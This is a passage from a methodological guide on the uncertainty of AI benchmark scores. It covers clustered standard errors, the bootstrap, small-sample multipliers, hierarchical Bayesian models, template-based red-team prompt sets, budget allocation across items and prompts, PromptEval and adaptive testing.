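An evaluator who only needs a standard error can get one without estimating the components. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The method subtracts the overall average from every result, adds up these deviations within each cluster, squares the totals and sums them:

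Clustered variance = (sum over clusters of the squared cluster total) / n²

Here n is the number of results. If the results in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up and the squared total is large. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the formula gives about the same answer as the ordinary one.

Miller found that, with real Anthropic models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the reading test DROP. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

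The same formula works for several conditions if the evaluator treats each item's results as a cluster. In the example with 200 items and five prompts, treating all 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.48 points, while clustering by item gives 2.93. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should cluster by group, which also accounts for the correlation among repeated runs of each item.

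Clustering by item gives the correct uncertainty for similar items, but only under these same prompts. Like the usual interval, it leaves out the variation between conditions. With 2,000 items, it would give an uncertainty of 0.93 points, when the correct figure for similar prompts is 1.29.

### Resampling items and conditions

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the data. To cover both sources of error, the evaluator draws 200 items at random from the 200 tested, with repeats allowed, draws five prompts from the five in the same way, and averages the corresponding cells of the table. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the standard deviation of the resulting averages is the standard error.

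Resampling only the items gives roughly the same answer as clustering by item. Jo and Wilson (2025) resample this way in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, using several rewordings of each question. The method suits rewordings drawn separately for each question, but it omits the condition component if the same few templates apply to every question.

Resampling both understates the condition component, because it multiplies that component's contribution by (C−1)/C, which removes a third of it when there are three conditions. It also overstates interaction and replicate error by counting them two to three times. These two biases nearly cancel in the example, where the bootstrap would give about 3.2 points instead of 3.07. Three conditions allow only ten distinct resamples of the conditions, so a mixed model or the t multipliers below are safer.

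### The cost of having few conditions

The usual 95% interval uses a multiplier of 1.96, which is appropriate when the evaluator knows how much the scores vary. With few conditions, the evaluator has only a rough estimate of this, so the interval needs a larger multiplier, which comes from Student's t distribution. The table shows the interval for benchmark accuracy over similar conditions when the observed standard deviation of the condition scores is 2 points.

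| Conditions | Multiplier | Points either side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.9 |

Going from three conditions to five halves the interval. Averaging alone would narrow it by only 23%, and the rest comes from a better estimate of the spread. Two conditions are nearly useless for this purpose, and going from ten to twenty narrows the interval by only half a point.

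For generalized accuracy, the multiplier is usually closer to 1.96 because much of the error comes from items, and benchmarks have many items. With five prompts, Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine variance estimates of different precision, gives a multiplier of about 1.98 for 200 items and 2.13 for 2,000 items. These multipliers assume that the conditions are a random sample from their family, which is seldom strictly true.

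### Small benchmarks and expensive tasks

Most pilots have fewer than a few hundred items, which causes a separate problem. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual error bars for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that they are typically too narrow for benchmarks this small.

Agent tests are often this small. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement, solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's method, which uses hierarchical Bayesian models and aims to give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

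These models use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has little data. Suppose a prompt scores 60% on 20 items while the average over prompts is 70%. If prompts typically differ by 2 points, nearly all of the 10-point gap is probably noise, and partial pooling moves the estimate to about 69.6%. If prompts typically differ by 10 points, the estimate moves only to about 65%.

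Three conditions provide little evidence about which of these cases applies, so the answer depends on the prior, which is the assumption the evaluator states before seeing the results. Some priors in the HiBayES examples put 95% of their weight on group differences with a standard deviation below about 4 points, for a model with accuracy near 67%. An evaluator who used such a prior for conditions would be assuming that conditions differ little. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

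Luettgau and colleagues applied the method to four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none, so they used a beta-binomial model, which fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but didn't clearly help o1 on hard tasks, a difference that averaging over effort levels would have hidden.

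In another example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is about 78%, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. They regard the plain average as an overestimate. That holds if the two domains should count equally, which makes the midpoint the right figure, but the plain average is right if each item should count equally.

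They also propose calling two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with little data, because the intervals are wide, and one from 10% to 90% contains almost any other. Before claiming equivalence, an evaluator should check that the interval for the difference between the models excludes any gap large enough to matter.

All three examples use real benchmarks, where nobody knows the true accuracy, so they don't show how often the intervals contain it.

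### Prompts built from shared templates

Safety tests often use hundreds of prompts generated from a few dozen templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026 by a company research lab, applies the design effect to these tests. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, so the prompts carry 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. With ten prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 1.9.

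Suppose 500 such prompts, 25 from each of 20 templates, produce no harmful response. If the prompts were independent, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 0.6%. Using the effective number of prompts, 147, in the same formula raises this limit to 2.0%. The beta-binomial calculation preferred in the paper gives 1.2%, so using the effective number overcorrects here.

Writing 100 templates with five prompts each would lower the beta-binomial limit to 0.7% without increasing the total number of prompts. New templates are therefore a better use of effort than new variations of old ones. However, the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other tests, because a run with no harmful responses has no variation to estimate it from.

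Adaptive attacks must be counted differently. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the reply to the one before, the paper counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start over with another operator or random seed and use no information from the first.

### Dividing 1,000 calls

The table compares ways to allocate 1,000 calls, where a call is one run of one item. It gives standard errors in points, based on the components from the 200-item example (0.16 for items, 0.0004 for conditions, and 0.03 each for interaction and replicates). Both targets cover similar prompts. In a rotated design, each item runs under only some of the prompts, and the evaluator assigns prompts to items at random in equal numbers.

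| Design | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one prompt, five runs each | 3.71 | 2.41 |
| 200 items, all under the same five prompts | 3.07 | 1.18 |
| 200 items, each under five of 20 prompts | 2.97 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 2.49 | 2.14 |
| 1,000 items, rotated through five prompts | 1.73 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 items, rotated through 20 prompts | 1.55 | 0.89 |

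As calculated earlier, giving each of five prompts fresh items nearly halves the error for generalized accuracy. The error for benchmark accuracy stays the same, although the benchmarks differ in length. Using the calls to rerun one prompt is the worst choice for either target.

Rotation also allows an evaluation to use 20 prompts instead of five without making more calls. The only extra work is writing and checking the prompts. However, rotation makes comparisons between prompts noisier, because different prompts are tested on different items.

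A simple stopping rule is to add conditions until the condition component, divided by the number of conditions, is less than a tenth of the other error terms combined. Differences between conditions then add less than 5% to the standard error of generalized accuracy. In the example, this takes five prompts with 200 crossed items, or 19 prompts with 1,000 rotated items.

New items aren't free either. If the evaluator rotates enough prompts, the number of runs per item that gives the most precision for the money is:

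Runs per item = √[(cost of an item / cost of a call) × (interaction + replicate) / item]

With these components, an evaluator should run each item about twice if writing an item costs as much as ten calls, and about six times if it costs as much as 100, using a different prompt for each run.

### Messing's design studies

Messing projected the error of 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark AILuminate, using 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts. Judge models rated each response as safe or unsafe. The conditions here are ways of grading a response rather than eliciting one. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.)

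| Design | Cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one judge | 1 | Baseline |
| Three prompts, three judges | 9 times | 49% lower |
| Five prompts, three judges, eight runs each | 120 times | A further 5% lower |

Nine independent repetitions would have cut the error by 67%, so correlation already makes the reduction smaller at the second design. After that, extra calls barely reduce the error, and the projected gains flatten out at roughly 1,000 calls.

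Most of the improvement comes from adding judges, because differences in their strictness were the largest source of variance. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7% of the variance. Applying the published variance shares to smaller designs suggests that three judges with one prompt would cut the error by just under 40% at three times the cost, while three prompts with one judge would cut it by about 17%. On the same budget, using more judges and fewer responses lowered the projected error by 9%.

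MMLU is scored with an answer key instead of judges, and the best allocation was quite different. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing compared three ways to allocate the same budget on a pool of 200 items: running each item three times under one prompt, running as many items as possible once under one prompt, and following the projections from a 30-item pilot.

The plan guided by the projections used the remaining 170 items first and added prompts only when the items ran out. Running each item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the guided plan at every budget. The plan with one run per item stopped improving once it had used all 200 items, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the guided plan.

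Prompts account for only 2.7% of the variance, but they made such a difference because the simulation measured accuracy on the fixed pool. Once every item in the pool has been run, there is no item error left, and most of the remaining error comes from the choice of prompt. Extra prompts would have helped far less in estimating accuracy on similar questions outside the pool.

Researchers can therefore use a pilot to choose a good design even if the pilot's estimates are rough. In Messing's simulations under the standard assumptions, the projections always identified the most useful change. In another test, a small pilot led to the same general guidance as a run eight times larger. The guidance still depends on which prompts and judges the pilot included.

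### Estimating 100 prompts from a few runs

An evaluator who wants the whole spread of scores over many prompts needs a different method. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which fills in most of the crossed table by prediction. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the prompts with the fewest runs so far, then one of the items with the fewest runs that hasn't yet met this prompt. Run that pair, and repeat until the budget is spent.
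2. Fit a logistic model in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal a quality value for the prompt minus a difficulty value for the item.
3. For each prompt, combine the observed results with the model's predictions for the items it didn't run.
4. Read the median and other percentiles from the completed scores.

The simplest version of the method uses only the test results, while others also use features of the prompt's text. In tests with 15 open models on MMLU, the method accurately estimated the percentiles of scores across 100 prompt templates, using only as many model calls as two ordinary single-prompt runs. Averaging each prompt's results directly would fail with so few calls. If 1,600 calls are spread over 100 prompts, each prompt is tested on only 16 items, so its raw score has a standard error of about 12 points and the prompts look far more different than they are.

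Estimating the median often took only 200 calls, but estimating the extremes took more. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer might achieve, so the method is least precise at the percentile most useful for estimating best performance. It also assumes that a better prompt raises the log-odds equally on every item, which leaves out any interaction between prompt and item. The balanced rotation in step 1 is enough for a plain average and doesn't depend on this assumption.

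### Choosing items during the test

Adaptive testing uses fewer model calls by skipping items that would add little information. Jo and Wilson calculate the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability, the item's difficulty, and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Their algorithm picks the item that is most informative at the current ability estimate, usually one the model has about an even chance of solving. It runs that item under several rewordings, updates the estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

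With seven small open models and 20 rewordings per question, it used 4–27% of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those from the full benchmark. However, the item values must come from earlier tests on many models. The result is a position on an ability scale rather than an accuracy, and it will be wrong if the model of ability doesn't fit.

The standard errors may also be too small. The algorithm multiplies each question's information by the number of rewordings, which assumes that a model's answers to them are independent once its ability and the question's difficulty are known. But a particular question may be unusually easy for a model for reasons that affect every rewording. If this left a correlation of 0.3 between the answers, the 20 rewordings would provide as much information as about three independent ones, and the true standard error would be about 2.6 times the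 reported one. Asking more questions with fewer rewordings of each would reduce the problem.

### Rules for each target

When estimating benchmark accuracy, it is better to run every item once before repeating any. The remaining calls are better used on new prompts than on reruns, with the prompts rotated across items if there are more prompts than runs per item. Five conditions are a sensible minimum because with fewer, the t multiplier makes the confidence interval much wider. Ten are better if accuracy differs between conditions by more than a point or two.

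To estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator should add new items first and run each item once, rotating prompts across items. If no more items are available, a handful of conditions is usually enough, though a long benchmark needs more.

Comparisons between two models should use the same items and conditions for both. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed:

Items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one item) / (difference to detect)²

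In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level takes 969 items. That figure uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated correlation implies 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. The formula leaves out differences in how the models respond to a prompt. With the model-by-condition component from the earlier example, a test with a single prompt can't reliably detect a gap below 5.6 points, however many items it has. Using five prompts lowers that limit to 2.5 points.

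If the goal is to estimate a model's best performance, no number of conditions is enough in the same sense, because the next one might do better. The evaluator can stop when further searching would take more effort than the people the test is meant to represent would make. With 1,000 calls, an evaluator could try eight conditions on the same 50 items, run the best two on another 150, and score the better one on 300 fresh items. That score would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Maia Polo and colleagues found that combining PromptEval with this kind of step-by-step elimination picked better prompts than an earlier method.

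### Choosing dissimilar conditions

The benchmark's original wording is only one condition, and it may be an unusual one. Jo and Wilson compared scores on the original questions with average scores over many rewordings. The two differed systematically in 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, by as much as 15 points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the largest difference was 8 points.

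An evaluator can list the ways real uses differ, such as length, layout, examples or tone, and choose one condition for each before choosing a second for any. Drawing the conditions for each at random is better than hand-picking extremes, which exaggerate how much conditions normally vary.

Automatic paraphrasing tends to produce near-duplicates. For a test of grading prompts, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 variations and deleted those that were too similar until 100 remained. Prompts that are worded differently may still give nearly identical results, so the pilot's results on each item are a better guide to how much prompts differ than their wording is. If the results from two prompts agree as often as the results from two runs of one prompt, the second prompt adds little beyond a rerun.

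Low correlation can also come from a faulty condition. A prompt that causes answers to be cut off or misparsed will give results that differ from all the others, which makes it look valuable. Before keeping an unusual condition, the evaluator should read some of its transcripts and check that it belongs to the same family as the others. The evaluator also shouldn't drop a valid condition because its score is low, since that would turn an estimate of average performance into a partial search for the best performance.
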